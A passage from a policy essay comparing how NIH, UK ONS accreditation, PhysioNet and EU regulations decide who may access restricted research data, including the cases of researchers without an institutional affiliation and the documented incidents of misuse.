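A former NIH official and Terry Jernigan, the study's co-director, told McIntire that an unidentified researcher in China obtained the ABCD data in 2024 by faking a tie to an American university. NIH told the New York Times that it had since made changes to prevent this. It is unclear whether the researcher also impersonated a signing official or got around that step some other way.

NIH has also moved the ABCD data to a new platform. The ABCD Study's *Letter to ABCD Participants and Parents* lists the conditions for using the platform: applicants must belong to an accredited institute or university, use highly secure computers, take training in responsible data use and have no record of misuse or scientific misconduct. NIH also requires them to pass a knowledge test. NIH has kept the institutional requirement and added checks on the individual, which suggests it no longer thinks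 an institution's assurance is enough.

### Sixty-three incidents

One well-documented scandal can't show how often restricted data are mishandled. McIntire reviewed government records on 28 human genomic repositories that NIH controls and found at least 63 occasions since 2007 on which data were improperly released to researchers, put to unapproved uses or left vulnerable to theft. In dozens of these cases, NIH suspended researchers' access and demanded that they destroy the data.

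NIH told McIntire that it approved more than 92,000 access requests over the same period. There were therefore about seven known incidents for every 10,000 approvals, or three or four incidents a year. Counting by request makes the rate look lower, though, because one investigator usually makes several requests. At the recent average of about four requests per investigator a year, 92,000 requests would represent some 23,000 years of use by individual investigators, and the rate would still be low, at one known incident for roughly every 370 of those years.

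The true rate is probably higher. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NIH lacked the resources to monitor all the downloads properly and might be missing violations that researchers did not report. In the Philadelphia case, scientists at other universities raised the alarm after reading a published paper. NIH might never learn about someone who misuses data and publishes nothing.

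Even a perfect count would not show whether requiring an institution's signature prevents misuse. Nearly everyone who downloaded these data needed an institution's approval, so there is no group of unaffiliated users to compare them with. The rate might be low because universities are vigilant, or because most geneticists don't want to misuse anyone's data. The 63 incidents also include improper releases to researchers, some of which may have been the repositories' own mistakes.

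### Officials who sign without checking

One objection is that signing officials may approve requests without checking them closely. They work in grants offices, may handle dozens of forms a week, and probably can't tell whether a plan to compare polygenic scores is sincere.

The Inspector General's audit, carried out between June 2017 and September 2018, supports the objection in the case of foreign institutions. NIH's security guidance treated training as a key control and strongly recommended a security plan, but the auditors found that NIH did not verify whether foreign investigators had done the training or whether their institutions had a plan. The auditors also examined 20 foreign investigators' requests, a small sample chosen by judgement, and found that NIH had followed its policy in approving all of them. They did not test whether the data were safe afterwards.

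The auditors made six recommendations. NIH agreed to keep its policy up to date with threats to national security. It also accepted that training and security plans should be required, although for training it promised only to examine whether this was feasible. It refused to conduct a risk assessment for foreign investigators, develop a new security framework, add controls for those investigators, or verify that the training and planning requirements had been met. It argued that institutions had already agreed to these duties when they signed, and that the auditors' fears were about people with bad intentions, whom training would not stop. That is a fair point about training, but signatures would not stop such people either, because an official who attests that a professor is in good standing has not discovered what the professor plans to do.

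A defender could reply that the official's signature is useful even if she checks nothing. When a parent guarantees a student's rent, the landlord has someone who must pay if the student doesn't, and can let the parent decide how closely to watch the student. Similarly, NIH can let each university choose its own checks, as long as the university faces consequences when they fail.

This reply holds only if careless universities are penalized. Cleveland State's officials certified Pesta's compliance after receiving a written warning. NIH questioned the university's training and demanded a plan to fix the problems, but White mentions no suspension of the university itself. NIH has good reason to hesitate to suspend a university, because doing so would stop the work of innocent researchers, many of whom NIH pays. The threat of suspension may still make universities careful, but it would be more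 convincing if NIH sometimes carried it out, as UK Biobank did with three institutions in 2026, or at least asked a sample of universities each year to produce the security plans they claim to have.

### Universities that cannot promise to pay

The accountability argument also relies on an institution's wealth, but a data holder may be legally unable to collect from a state university after a breach. Many American state universities can't agree to indemnify a data holder, or cover its losses, because state constitutions or statutes forbid public bodies to take on open-ended debts. These universities are also often immune from private lawsuits for damages in federal court.

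NIH does not ask for indemnity in either its 2015 terms or its current ones, so state universities can sign without breaking state law. NIH is also in a stronger position than a charity or company would be with the same contract, because the federal government can sue a state in federal court where a private party could not.

It is hard to see what compensation NIH would claim. Nobody stole money from the families in the ABCD Study, and a court would struggle to put a price on the use of their children's records to argue that some races are less intelligent. If parents became less willing to enrol their children in future studies, that damage would be even harder to measure. Compensation may matter more to a company whose data have commercial value.

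So an institution's wealth is a poor reason for NIH to require an institutional affiliation. If NIH accepts a state university that can't indemnify it, it can't reasonably reject a retired epidemiologist because she couldn't pay for a breach. She might be able to offer more than the university by promising to indemnify NIH and buying insurance to back the promise, if an insurer would sell it to her. But for a large university, the risk to its other researchers' access is a more serious threat than having to pay, and the epidemiologist has no colleagues whose access she could put at risk.

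### Which jobs the signature does

Of the five jobs that data holders give institutions, discipline has the clearest evidence behind it. Cleveland State investigated and dismissed its professor, which NIH could not have done, but it acted late, after the harm had occurred.

The evidence on legal responsibility is more limited. The signature gave NIH an organisation with strong reasons to answer its instructions about destroying data and training staff. It did not produce compensation or bind Fuerst. NIH's new power to seek an injunction might help in a similar case, but White describes no attempt to obtain one here.

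Institutions probably confirm most researchers' identities correctly, since universities know whom they employ. No one has published a failure rate, and the fake affiliation in 2024 shows that the check can fail with sensitive data. An institution's signature does little to establish a researcher's competence. Cleveland State could confirm that Pesta was a professor in good standing, but that was no evidence that a specialist in management knew how to handle thousands of genomes.

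Requiring an institution's signature appears to have worked least well for security. The university expected Pesta to use its laptop and apparently didn't notice that he was using his own computer. Larger and better-funded institutions need supervision too. A later audit by the HHS Office of Inspector General, *NIH’s Cybersecurity of the All of Us Research Program’s Data*, examined how NIH oversaw the institution that runs the All of Us data centre. It recommended, among other things, that NIH make this institution limit access to its systems and to participants' detailed data. NIH accepted all five recommendations.

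If an institution's signature matters mainly because the institution can discipline the researcher, that justifies requiring an employer, but it doesn't justify NIH's rule about rank, which accepts requests from tenured professors and refuses them from postdocs. A university can usually dismiss a postdoc, or decline to renew her contract, far more easily than it can dismiss a tenured professor. Cleveland State needed two committees and a provost's decision to remove Pesta, who had tenure, and then spent years defending itself in court.

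## The case for accrediting the person

Individual researchers are the ones who can misread a table or copy a file onto a stranger's laptop, so a data holder might do better to check them directly than to ask their employers about them. Cleveland State gave NIH assurances about Bryan Pesta, but NIH learned little from them about how he would use the data. On this view, a data holder should test whether an applicant can handle the data, train her, have her sign a promise in her own name, publish that name, and revoke her access if she breaks the promise.

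Researchers can keep their accreditation when they change jobs or leave employment altogether. Accrediting individuals also makes penalties easier to impose, because suspending one statistician, unlike suspending a university, stops only her work and perhaps delays her co-authors. Researchers therefore have more reason to take the threat of suspension seriously.

Accreditation can't reliably show that a person is honest. An exam can test whether a statistician knows how to publish a table without exposing anyone in it, but not whether she would refuse to sell the file. A check for past misconduct won't catch a first offender. The data therefore need some other protection from accredited people who turn out to be dishonest. Britain relies mostly on a secure enclave, while PhysioNet, an American repository that lets people download hospital records, relies mostly on the person's own promise.

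### Accreditation in Britain

Part 5 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 lets British public authorities share de-identified data for research in the public interest, apart from data they hold to provide health services or adult social care. The UK Statistics Authority, which oversees official statistics, accredits the researchers, their projects and the enclaves where they work. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) handles researchers' applications and runs one of the enclaves, the Secure Research Service.

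Suppose a freelance statistician wants to check a published estimate of the gender pay gap. ONS requires a degree with a substantial proportion of mathematics or statistics, at lower second-class honours or above. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accredited Researcher Application Guidance* (2019) suggested that about half the degree should cover research methods and analysis. Degrees in psychology, geography and economics could count. Without a suitable degree, she would need at least three years' experience of quantitative research. Under the 2019 guidance, this experience could come from several jobs or from student research, but she had to name the statistical techniques she had used.

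The condition doesn't depend on rank. A postdoc with a statistics degree meets it as easily as her professor does, whereas only the professor could apply for data through dbGaP.

The statistician then takes Safe Researcher Training, a free course on data security, personal responsibility and disclosure control, and has to pass an assessment on it. Disclosure control means making sure that published results reveal nothing about an individual. For example, if a town has only one dentist, a table of average pay by occupation and town would reveal that dentist's pay. ONS verifies the statistician's degree or experience, and she accepts a declaration that commits her to keeping the data confidential. The UK Statistics Authority adds her name to a public register unless she can give a good reason for leaving it off. Her accreditation lasts five years, and to renew it she has to pass the assessment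 again.

She still has no data at this point, because each project needs its own approval. The UK Statistics Authority's *Accessing Data via the Research Accreditation Framework* describes the process. Staff at her chosen enclave send her application to the Research Accreditation Panel, where three members, at least one of them independent, consider it. They look at whether the research is lawful, ethical and in the public interest, whether she needs the data she requested, and whether she will publish the results. The public authority that owns the data must also agree, and it can refuse. Everyone who will use the data must be named on the application and be accredited too.

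The Authority bases this system on the Five Safes, a framework that divides data protection into safe people, safe projects, safe places, safe data and safe outputs. Accrediting the researcher addresses only the first. The enclave's staff remove identifying details before she sees the data and check her results before she can take them away, so a mistake or lie would have to get past them before it did much harm.

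The Act also created criminal offences for disclosing personal information in breach of its rules. Prosecutors can charge the statistician without her employer's agreement, or if she has no employer at all. This partly replaces an employer's power to discipline her, though prosecution is much more severe than a misconduct hearing, and prosecutors would presumably reserve it for serious cases.

### Safe Rooms, SafePods and working from home

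Where the statistician can work depends on her data and on whether she has an employer. ONS gives each project an access level based on conditions set by the data owners. At Level 1 she must use a Safe Room, a SafePod or a SafePoint. At Level 2 she could also work in her employer's office, and at Level 3 from home.

ONS has Safe Rooms at its offices in Titchfield, Hampshire, and Newport, South Wales. They are open from nine to four on weekdays, and researchers have to book. SafePods are small, self-contained secure rooms around the country, mostly at universities and research institutions, and SafePoint is a set of secure desks at the London School of Economics. Any accredited researcher with a project on the Secure Research Service can use all of these, whoever employs her. She can't use her phone while connected to the service, except to receive a login code. The freelancer may well work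 inside a university, but she doesn't need the university to sign anything for her.

To work in an office or at home, she would need an employer with an Assured Organisational Connectivity agreement, under which ONS approves the organisation's premises, management and computer security. *Data access across the UK*, by ADR UK, a partnership that makes government data available to researchers, counts 156 of these agreements, including 67 in London, four in Wales and three in the East Midlands. A one-person company could perhaps apply, since the standards ONS describes don't include a minimum size, but a freelancer would have to pay to meet them herself. Otherwise she has to travel, which could take a short bus ride or most of a day.

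A project takes the level of its most restricted dataset. A professor who analyses Level 3 data at home must use a Safe Room or a SafePod, like everyone else, once she adds a Level 1 dataset to her project. Having an employer therefore gives a researcher no advantage with the most restricted data on the service, and matters only when the data are safe enough to use in an office or at home. NIH does nearly the opposite, and asks for an institution because the researcher will take the data away.

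ONS forbids all access from outside the UK. In 2019 the UK Statistics Authority allowed people based overseas to apply for accreditation, but their projects had to take place in a secure environment in the UK and benefit the British public. A freelance statistician in Nairobi would have had to fly to Britain and book a secure room. The rule probably exists partly because British courts can't easily act against someone in another country, which matters more when that person has no employer.

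### Where the institution comes back

The conditions for full accreditation say nothing about an employer, but one keeps turning up in the procedures around them.

To start an application, the statistician needs an account on ONS's online system, and ONS asks for the name of her organisation and an email address there. In 2019, the UK Statistics Authority let anyone applying "in a private capacity" write "none" for the organisation, and it would use their personal contact details. ONS's current instructions don't mention private applicants or the self-employed.

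Provisional accreditation, which is for people who don't yet have the degree or the experience, requires an employer. A fully accredited researcher must agree to supervise the applicant's work and take responsibility if she breaks her declaration. In principle, a professor could give this personal guarantee for anyone she trusted, but ONS requires the supervisor and applicant to work for the same organisation. A self-taught data analyst from outside the university therefore can't use this route to join a professor's project, even if the professor is willing to supervise.

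The UK Statistics Authority's *Provisional Accredited Researcher Application Guidance* (2021) also required applicants to work for the same organisation as their supervisor. Private applicants, who were told to write "none" for their organisation, could hardly meet this condition. The Authority probably copied the sentence from its guidance on full accreditation.

The UK Data Service, which distributes social and economic data to researchers, goes much further. It offers ONS data through its own enclave, SecureLab, and it too requires users to be accredited under the Digital Economy Act. But according to its *Apply to access ONS data*, nearly all its controlled datasets are open only to researchers who are based in the UK and affiliated with a UK organisation that will take legal responsibility for them. Someone senior there, such as the head of research contracts, must countersign the user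 agreement. The agreement covers one person at one organisation, so a researcher who changes jobs needs a new one even if her accreditation is still valid.

The countersignature gives the UK Data Service an organisation to hold responsible. This is the accountability argument again, applied to data that the researcher never takes home. Computer security can't be the reason for the requirement, because users of SecureLab and of ONS's own service may both connect from a SafePod. The freelancer could sit in the same room at the same university and get into one enclave but not the other.

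Scotland also requires both affiliation and individual accreditation. Research Data Scotland requires researchers to remain employed by or affiliated with an approved organisation throughout a project, according to its page *researcher approvals and training*. Since 30 October 2025, they have also needed individual accreditation to use its Researcher Access Service. For a freelancer, this is worse than either requirement alone, because she could complete all the training and still be unable to get access.

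The UK Data Service turns back applicants who give a personal email address, such as Gmail, on its application form if they belong to a category of user whose affiliation it has to verify. It makes exceptions, for instance when an organisation doesn't give its staff individual addresses.

### Whether a self-employed person can finish the process

The freelance statistician can probably get through the whole process at ONS, but nothing ONS currently publishes for applicants confirms it.

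Her degree qualifies her and the training is open to her. The account form is the first doubtful step. If she trades under a business name and has a matching email address, she could fill it in truthfully, and ONS might accept that. If she has only a Gmail address, she would have to write to the support team and ask. After that, the project criteria don't depend on who employs her, and she can use a Safe Room. The owner of the pay data could still refuse her, because owners have full discretion. A cautious official might understandably prefer applicants from universities, and she might never learn that this was why she was refused.

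The retired epidemiologist would qualify as easily as the statistician, and perhaps more easily after thirty years of research. But accreditation under the Act would probably not give her access to the patient records she knows best, because the Act excludes data that the health service holds in order to treat people.

It would be useful to know how many people are in the statistician's position. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* (2026), a consultation on changes to the criteria, the scheme has accredited more than 6,400 researchers to work in 12 enclaves on nearly 1,300 projects. These are totals since the scheme began, so they probably include people whose five-year accreditation has expired. The Authority doesn't report how many of the 6,400 work for universities, government or companies and how many are self-employed. Even 50 self-employed researchers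 would show that the route works in practice, while a count of zero would give the Authority a reason to look at the account form.

The consultation also gives no figures for breaches or for researchers who have lost their accreditation. ONS is unusually well placed to produce them because it monitors its service continuously and checks everything that leaves it, so it should notice far more than NIH can once data has been downloaded. Published figures, with self-employed users shown separately, would be the best available test of whether researchers without an employer break the rules more often.

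### The 2026 consultation

The consultation opened on 31 July 2026 and closes on 23 October, so the Authority has not yet made a decision. It says the current criteria are more than five years old, and based the new draft on a 2025 review that included a survey and focus groups.

The main change for applicants is that someone without a suitable degree would need at least two years of applied research experience instead of three years of quantitative research experience. The UK Statistics Authority would also accept a degree with relevant training in analysis or research methods, including mixed methods, which combine statistics with material such as interviews. A sociologist who had mostly done interviews might qualify only under the new wording.

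This would let more people in, although the experience rule helps unaffiliated researchers less than it seems to. Someone who has never worked in a research organisation may find two years of applied research nearly as hard to show as three. Much depends on whether ONS would count unpaid or freelance work, which the draft doesn't specify. The lower requirement also makes the training more important. A researcher with little background in statistics is more likely to miss the single dentist in the table, though enclave staff should catch it when they check her results.

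The draft leaves employers out of the conditions for researchers. An applicant would need the degree or the experience, and would have to complete the training, appear on the register and sign the declaration. The Authority would take steps to verify her identity. For provisional accreditation, the draft requires a fully accredited supervisor but doesn't require the two to share an employer. ONS could keep the shared-employer requirement that is in its current guidance. If ONS dropped it, a professor could vouch for the self-taught analyst on her project. That would give people outside institutions a real route to accreditation and still leave somebody responsible for them.

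The list of purposes that count as being in the public interest also helps, because it includes replicating, validating and challenging existing research, such as official statistics. A freelancer could therefore propose a project that only checks someone else's pay estimate.

The penalties would apply to the person. The Authority could suspend or withdraw accreditation from a researcher who lied on her application, broke the terms of her access, broke data protection law, or negligently let someone without accreditation see identifiable data. It could tell the enclaves about her, so she couldn't move from one to another. Her colleagues could continue the project without her, as long as at least one accredited researcher remained.

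The vaguest ground would let the Authority act against a researcher who had "brought the accreditation scheme into disrepute". That could cover someone who posts jokes about the people in her dataset. It might also worry someone whose honest work embarrasses a government department, and a freelancer has no university lawyer to defend her. She could appeal, but the appeal would go to the Authority, which made the original decision. This isn't evidence that the Authority would misuse the power, but a scheme that deals with researchers individually needs an appeal they can trust, because they have no institution to support them.

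### PhysioNet and the personal signature

PhysioNet relies on the individual far more than Britain's system does. The Laboratory for Computational Physiology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) manages it with NIH funding. Most of what it holds is open to anyone. Its best-known restricted collection, MIMIC, contains de-identified records of patients treated at a Boston hospital. Users who pass the checks can download these records to their own computers.

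PhysioNet separates the checks into credentialing and training. For credentialing, an applicant submits information about herself and her research, and a staff member decides whether she has a legitimate interest in the data. For training, she uploads a report showing she has completed a course on research with human data. Staff review usually takes one to two weeks. MIMIC requires both checks, though some restricted datasets do not.

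She then signs a data use agreement with the MIT laboratory for each dataset, and no institution signs on her behalf. She promises not to try to identify anyone or give anyone else access, to take "reasonable and prudent care" of the data's security, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. If she finds something that might identify a patient, she has to report it by email. If she publishes, she has to share her code. Colleagues in the same laboratory and students in the same class each have to go through the process themselves.

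The agreement is shorter and more lenient than NIH's terms for genetic data. It has no detailed security standard, and PhysioNet's licence has no end date and doesn't require the user to delete anything. Either side can end the agreement at any time. The user's promises still bind her afterwards, but she may still have the file.

The result is a much larger and more varied group of users. PhysioNet has more than 250,000 registered users from over 180 countries, and more than 49,000 articles have referred to its resources since 2001. Most of those users may have come only for the open data, and PhysioNet doesn't say how many hold credentials. But demand for credentials is clearly large. ORCID (2022), a non-profit that gives researchers a permanent identifier and an online record of their work, reported that PhysioNet's staff typically reviewed about 350 applications a week. At that rate, a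 little over three weeks of applications would equal the number of investigators who request controlled-access data from NIH in a year.

This weakens NIH's claim that dealing with investigators directly would be too burdensome. However, PhysioNet checks each applicant less deeply than NIH might want to, and it has still struggled at times to keep up. In December 2020, it stopped taking new applications for about two and a half weeks so that staff could clear a backlog (PhysioNet, 2020). In April 2022, it warned applicants of delays of up to 45 days (PhysioNet, 2022). If a repository has too few staff to check people individually, applicants wait, and those with unusual backgrounds are likely to wait longest because their applications take more work.

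NIH's rule about permanent employees and signing officials seems not to apply to PhysioNet because the MIT laboratory's staff, not federal employees, decide on requests. If NIH adopted its December 2025 draft policy unchanged, PhysioNet would probably have to tighten its security and restrict sharing with some countries, but it could still accept people without an institutional affiliation.

### How PhysioNet treats independent applicants

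People without an institution can apply to PhysioNet, but the process favors those who have one. MIMIC's instructions ask for an institutional affiliation and describe an institutional email address as "not required, but helpful". PhysioNet advises applicants who want to avoid delays to add such an address or link an ORCID record that shows where they work. Its 2022 notice about delays told applicants to use an institutional or educational address as their main one.

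References work in a similar way. Students and postdocs must name their supervisor. Others may need a reference if they don't appear on their organisation's website, and the suggested reference for MIMIC is a supervisor or colleague. The retired epidemiologist could easily find a former colleague to vouch for her work. But the reference is also supposed to verify the applicant's current affiliation, and her colleague could only verify her past one.

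An ORCID record may help an unaffiliated researcher more. PhysioNet's staff check who added each entry and give more weight to those added by a university or publisher than to those the researcher entered herself. A retired scientist could have thirty years of publisher-added papers showing that she is who she claims to be and knows the field. This is about as close as anyone has come to checking a person's competence from her own record rather than her employer's word. It works much less well for a talented beginner, who has no papers and no university to add entries.

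The *Application for Credentialed Access* from APTOS, an Asia-Pacific society for remote eye care, closely resembles PhysioNet's process but suggests a more straightforward way to treat independent applicants. APTOS tells independent researchers to enter "None" as their affiliation and grants access to each user "as an individual", though it strongly recommends an institutional email address.

Training can be an obstacle because of its price, which has little to do with data protection. PhysioNet recommends a course from the CITI Program, a commercial training provider that charges people who register as independent learners. PhysioNet's *CITI Course Instructions* tells them to register as "Massachusetts Institute of Technology Affiliates" instead, which makes the course free. The label exists to let people outside MIT take the training, and it gives them no position at the university. But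 the instructions are easy to miss. In a forum post, *Need Access to RadGraph2 Dataset from PhysioNet*, an applicant who had passed the credentialing check said they were stuck because they couldn't afford the course as an independent learner. They had emailed PhysioNet and CITI but got no reply. Choosing the MIT label would probably have solved the problem.

PhysioNet doesn't publish separate approval rates for people with and without an institution. Its rules allow for independent researchers, but judging by its advice, they probably face more questions and longer waits. It is unknown how many give up or fail to get access.

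### What is known about misuse

Researchers who analyse hospital notes often want to use large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Sending a patient's notes to such a model usually shares them with a third party, the company that runs it. This may be the most common kind of breach at PhysioNet, and the people responsible may not think of it as one.

PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) told users that the agreement prohibited sharing the data with such services. It suggested using a Microsoft service instead, with human review of the data switched off. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) was more cautious. It strongly recommended models that run on the researcher's own machines and no longer endorsed any outside platform. Researchers who use an outside platform must ensure that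 the company doesn't keep the data, train models on it or let anyone read it. PhysioNet warned that even services promising to retain nothing might keep copies in their logs.

PhysioNet wrote both notices after users asked about the rules. Those users were trying to follow them, and presumably others pasted in the notes without asking. PhysioNet can't count these cases because it can't see what happens on a user's laptop. The 2025 notice leaves compliance to the researcher and gives no number of breaches. An institution's signature might not help much either, since a hospital's signing official is unlikely to know which websites its researchers use.

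People also copy medical data from one site to another. Women in AI's *Open data is transforming medical AI* summarises *Copycats*, a study by Amelia Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues of what happens to medical imaging datasets after their release. *Copycats* examines how people re-upload the datasets to Kaggle and Hugging Face, two popular sites for sharing data and models. It shows how easily a downloaded file can end up somewhere its original owner can't control. The datasets were publicly available, though, so the study is not evidence that credentialed users break their promises.

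So neither country has a good measure of misuse by people approved as individuals. Their record may be excellent, or it may be poor and largely invisible, particularly at PhysioNet. The 63 incidents at NIH's genomic repositories don't show that misuse is more common there than at PhysioNet, which has none on record. NIH has a formal system for reporting incidents, and a repository that doesn't count its breaches will seem to have fewer.

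### Vetting without an enclave

A freelance statistician might analyse pay records in a SafePod on Mondays and hospital records from PhysioNet at home on Tuesdays. Both organisations would have checked her identity and trained her, and she would have signed a promise to each.

A careless or dishonest researcher can do only limited damage with the pay records, because she can't copy them to a disk and someone checks her tables before she gets them. She could still memorise a salary or two, and a cleverly designed table might get past the checker. With the PhysioNet file, her own good conduct is the only protection. She might leave her laptop on a train, let her brother use it, or forget about the backup drive when she moves house. If she sold the file, PhysioNet would find out only if someone reported it.

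PhysioNet could then cancel her credentials, which would keep her from new datasets, but she would still have the old one. The MIT laboratory could perhaps sue her for breach of contract, but the agreement names no damages. If she lived outside the United States, a lawsuit would be slow and uncertain. ONS avoids most of these problems by never giving researchers the file.

Personal vetting therefore protects data much better in an enclave than outside one. PhysioNet may still be right to allow downloads of MIMIC. Many thousands of researchers want the records, and a rule like NIH's would shut out many of them, especially in poorer countries. A leak would be a serious breach of trust, but because the records are de-identified, it probably wouldn't harm most patients. For data like these, a personal promise and a modest check may be enough.

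Genomes are a harder case, because DNA can identify a person and her relatives even after her name has been deleted. The ABCD Study's records are harder still, because the harm came from how Pesta's group used the data. PhysioNet's process probably would not have stopped that group. Pesta would surely have passed, and John Fuerst could have applied for his own credentials with only a plausible description of his research and a supervisor willing to answer an email.

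Britain's process would have been harder for them to abuse. Both men would have had to pass the training and be named on the project, and a panel would have considered the project's ethics. They might still have misled the panel about their purpose, as they misled NIH. But neither could have kept a copy of the data, so ONS could have stopped their analysis by cutting off their access on the day it learned what they were doing.

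Defenders of NIH's rule could object, largely correctly, that this comparison makes accreditation look better than it is, because the enclave provides most of the protection. Access granted on an institution's signature would also be safer in an enclave. For downloaded data, an institution still adds an employer's power to discipline, which a personal promise can't replace, though that power didn't extend to Fuerst.

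PhysioNet could narrow the gap without an enclave by giving each agreement an end date, asking users to confirm every year that they still need the data, and having them delete the files when they don't. Some would lie, and UK Biobank's trouble with 700 institutions suggests that many would not answer. But a freelancer who had forgotten the copy on her backup drive would at least get a reminder, and PhysioNet would learn roughly how many copies of its patient records were still in use.

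## The case for judging the project, whoever employs the applicant

An honest, well-trained researcher can still propose a study that isn't worth the risk to the people in the data, and a good study is no worse because its author has no job. On this view, a data holder should ask what the applicant wants to find out, which data she needs, how she will protect them and where she will analyse them. It should decide on those answers alone, even if she is a professor.

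Most data holders already judge projects to some extent. Britain's Research Accreditation Panel considers each one, and NIH's committees compare research use statements with participants' consent. But an NIH committee never sees a proposal from anyone the employment rule has excluded. Supporters of judging the project, whoever employs the applicant, think this loses good research for little gain in safety, because much of the harm comes from what people do with data, and you can tell little about that from an employer's name. Their case is stronger for an enclave than for downloads, because a good research question doesn't protect a copy of the data on someone's laptop.

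Two European Union laws appear to treat affiliation in opposite ways. The European Health Data Space Regulation, adopted in February 2025, lets people apply for health records regardless of who employs them. The Digital Services Act of 2022, which regulates online platforms, reserves the platforms' internal data for people who belong to a research organisation.

### Who may apply for European health data

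Under Article 67 of the health data regulation, any "natural or legal person" may apply for a permit to use the data. A natural person is a human being, so a retired epidemiologist could apply in her own name without a signing official. The preamble also lists "individual researchers" among those who should have access. Applications go to a health data access body, a public authority that decides on them. Each EU country must tell the European Commission by 26 March 2027 which body or bodies it has chosen.

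The regulation permits six purposes and reserves three of them for public bodies: protecting public health, making policy and producing official statistics. The epidemiologist could apply for data for any of the other three, which are scientific research on health or care, teaching at vocational or university level, and improving patients' treatment. Research includes developing products and training algorithms, so companies can apply too.

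Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people they describe, for instance by refusing someone a job or raising their insurance premium. The regulation also forbids using the data for advertising, for developing harmful products such as weapons, illicit drugs or cigarettes, or for anything that conflicts with a country's ethical rules.

The regulation requires the access body to check that the purpose is on the permitted list, that the applicant needs the data she requests, and that her plans are lawful and safe. The access body must also judge the applicant herself, by finding that she is qualified for the work and has appropriate expertise, such as a professional qualification in health care or research. An epidemiologist with thirty years' experience should pass this test, but a self-taught data analyst with an equally good idea might fail.

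None of the criteria mentions an employer. If an application meets all of them and any risks to national security are under control, the body must issue the permit. It can't refuse the epidemiologist because it prefers to deal with universities, as the owner of a British dataset might. If it refuses an application, it must give reasons and publish them within 30 working days.

The self-taught analyst can also ask the access body to do the calculation and send him anonymised statistics, such as a table of admissions by age. He would have to describe his professional activities, but the regulation doesn't require expertise for this kind of request.

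Individual countries could still bring back an institutional requirement. They may add stricter safeguards for some kinds of data, including genetic data and data from biobanks, and a cautious government might try to use this power to require an institution's signature for access to genomes. It is unclear whether that would be lawful, because the regulation lets individuals apply.

### The enclave, the fees and the fines

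Everyone with a permit must work in a "secure processing environment", the regulation's term for an enclave. Only people named in the permit can enter, the system logs what they do, and the access body checks that files contain no personal data before anyone downloads them.

Applicants must also show "sufficient technical and organisational measures" against misuse. The application only has to describe safeguards in proportion to the risks, but an official could read the requirement as a demand for an IT department. The epidemiologist would also be responsible under European data protection law for how she processes the records. If they concern individual patients, she must explain in her application how she will comply. She would have to write that explanation herself or pay someone to do it, whereas a professor can ask the university's lawyers to draft it.

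Access bodies may charge for assessing an application, refusing a permit and preparing the data. The regulation doesn't set the amounts. It allows countries to reduce fees for certain users and gives university researchers and very small businesses as examples, but it mentions individual researchers only in the preamble. The epidemiologist might therefore pay more than a professor for the same data, unless her country extended the discount to her. She would get an estimate before the body issued the permit, and if she withdrew then, she would owe only the costs already incurred.

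If she broke the rules, the body could revoke her permit, stop her analysis and bar her from all health data under the regulation for up to five years. It could also fine her up to €10 million for using data outside the terms of her permit. The maximum is €20 million for using data for a forbidden purpose, taking personal data out of the enclave or trying to identify patients, and a large company can face more. Fines must be proportionate, so the body is unlikely to fine a pensioner €20 million for a careless mistake. But a fine can deter someone who needs only one dataset and wouldn't mind a ban. Fines work less well against someone who has no money or lives abroad.

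An access body can consider applicants from outside the EU only if their country has joined the European system, which won't be possible until 2035, or gives EU applicants access on conditions no more restrictive than Europe's. The European Commission decides which countries qualify. A freelance statistician and a university professor in Nairobi would both have to wait for a decision about Kenya. NIH's employment rule might count against American applicants, since it prevents a freelancer in Lisbon from applying to dbGaP.

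All this is still untested, because the access rules apply only from 26 March 2029, and from 26 March 2031 for genetic data, clinical trials and research cohorts. Access bodies will then have to report every two years on the types of applicants, the permits they issued and refused, and the fines they imposed. If those reports count individuals separately, they will contain figures that neither NIH nor ONS has published.

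### Platform data under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act has special rules for platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. About 25 services had been designated under these rules by September 2026, including ChatGPT, which was recently added as a search engine, according to Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026). Article 40 requires these companies to give data to researchers who study "systemic risks", meaning broad harms such as threats to elections or to children.

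Article 40(4) covers data that the public can't see, such as records of what a platform recommended to its users. A national regulator decides whether an applicant becomes a "vetted researcher", and the status applies only to the project in the application. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces the conditions, the first of which is affiliation to a research organisation. Applicants must also be independent of commercial interests and disclose who funds the research.

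The definition of a research organisation comes from a 2019 copyright directive. It covers universities, research institutes and other bodies whose main goal is research, if they are non-profit, reinvest their profits in research or have a public-interest mission that a government recognises. The preamble to the Digital Services Act also allows for some civil society groups. The two epidemiologists who founded a research nonprofit might therefore qualify without having to find a third person to be their IT director, but the retired epidemiologist working alone would not.

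The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 29 October 2025, according to the Bulgarian Communications Regulation Commission's *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*. The regulator must verify the affiliation of every researcher named in an application. An employment contract or "any other form of legal association" with the organisation is sufficient evidence. This is much more generous than NIH's rule about permanent, senior employees. A postdoc could apply in her own name, and a retired professor with a formal honorary post might be able to.

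Applicants must then give details of their funding, justify the data they want, and explain how they will keep the data secure. They can support that explanation with a letter in which the research organisation commits to providing the necessary facilities. The regulator decides case by case whether the platform should send researchers the data or provide access in an enclave, but the affiliation condition applies in both cases.

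The applicant's location matters less than it does for health data. The research must concern risks in the EU, but the researcher can in principle be anywhere, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's policy paper *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act*.

Article 40(12) covers data that are already visible on the platform, such as public posts. The European Commission (2025) says this route includes researchers at not-for-profit bodies and associations. Applicants must meet the conditions on independence, funding and data protection, but they don't have to belong to a research organisation. Public posts are less sensitive than internal data, so it is reasonable to admit more people. These researchers mainly gain the ability to collect posts automatically and in bulk, because reading them one at a time is impractical for a subject as large as an election.

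### How applicants have fared

Platforms decide on requests for public data themselves, and the social network X has accepted only 4.7% of those it received. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaches of the Act. According to Stravato Emes (2026), in *Why Better Platform Data Won’t Show Regulators What They Need to See*, €40 million of this was for failures over researchers' access to data. X can hardly have been protecting confidential data, because anyone could buy equivalent access from it for $5,000 or more a month, as Marsh and Seiling (2026) point out in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40*.

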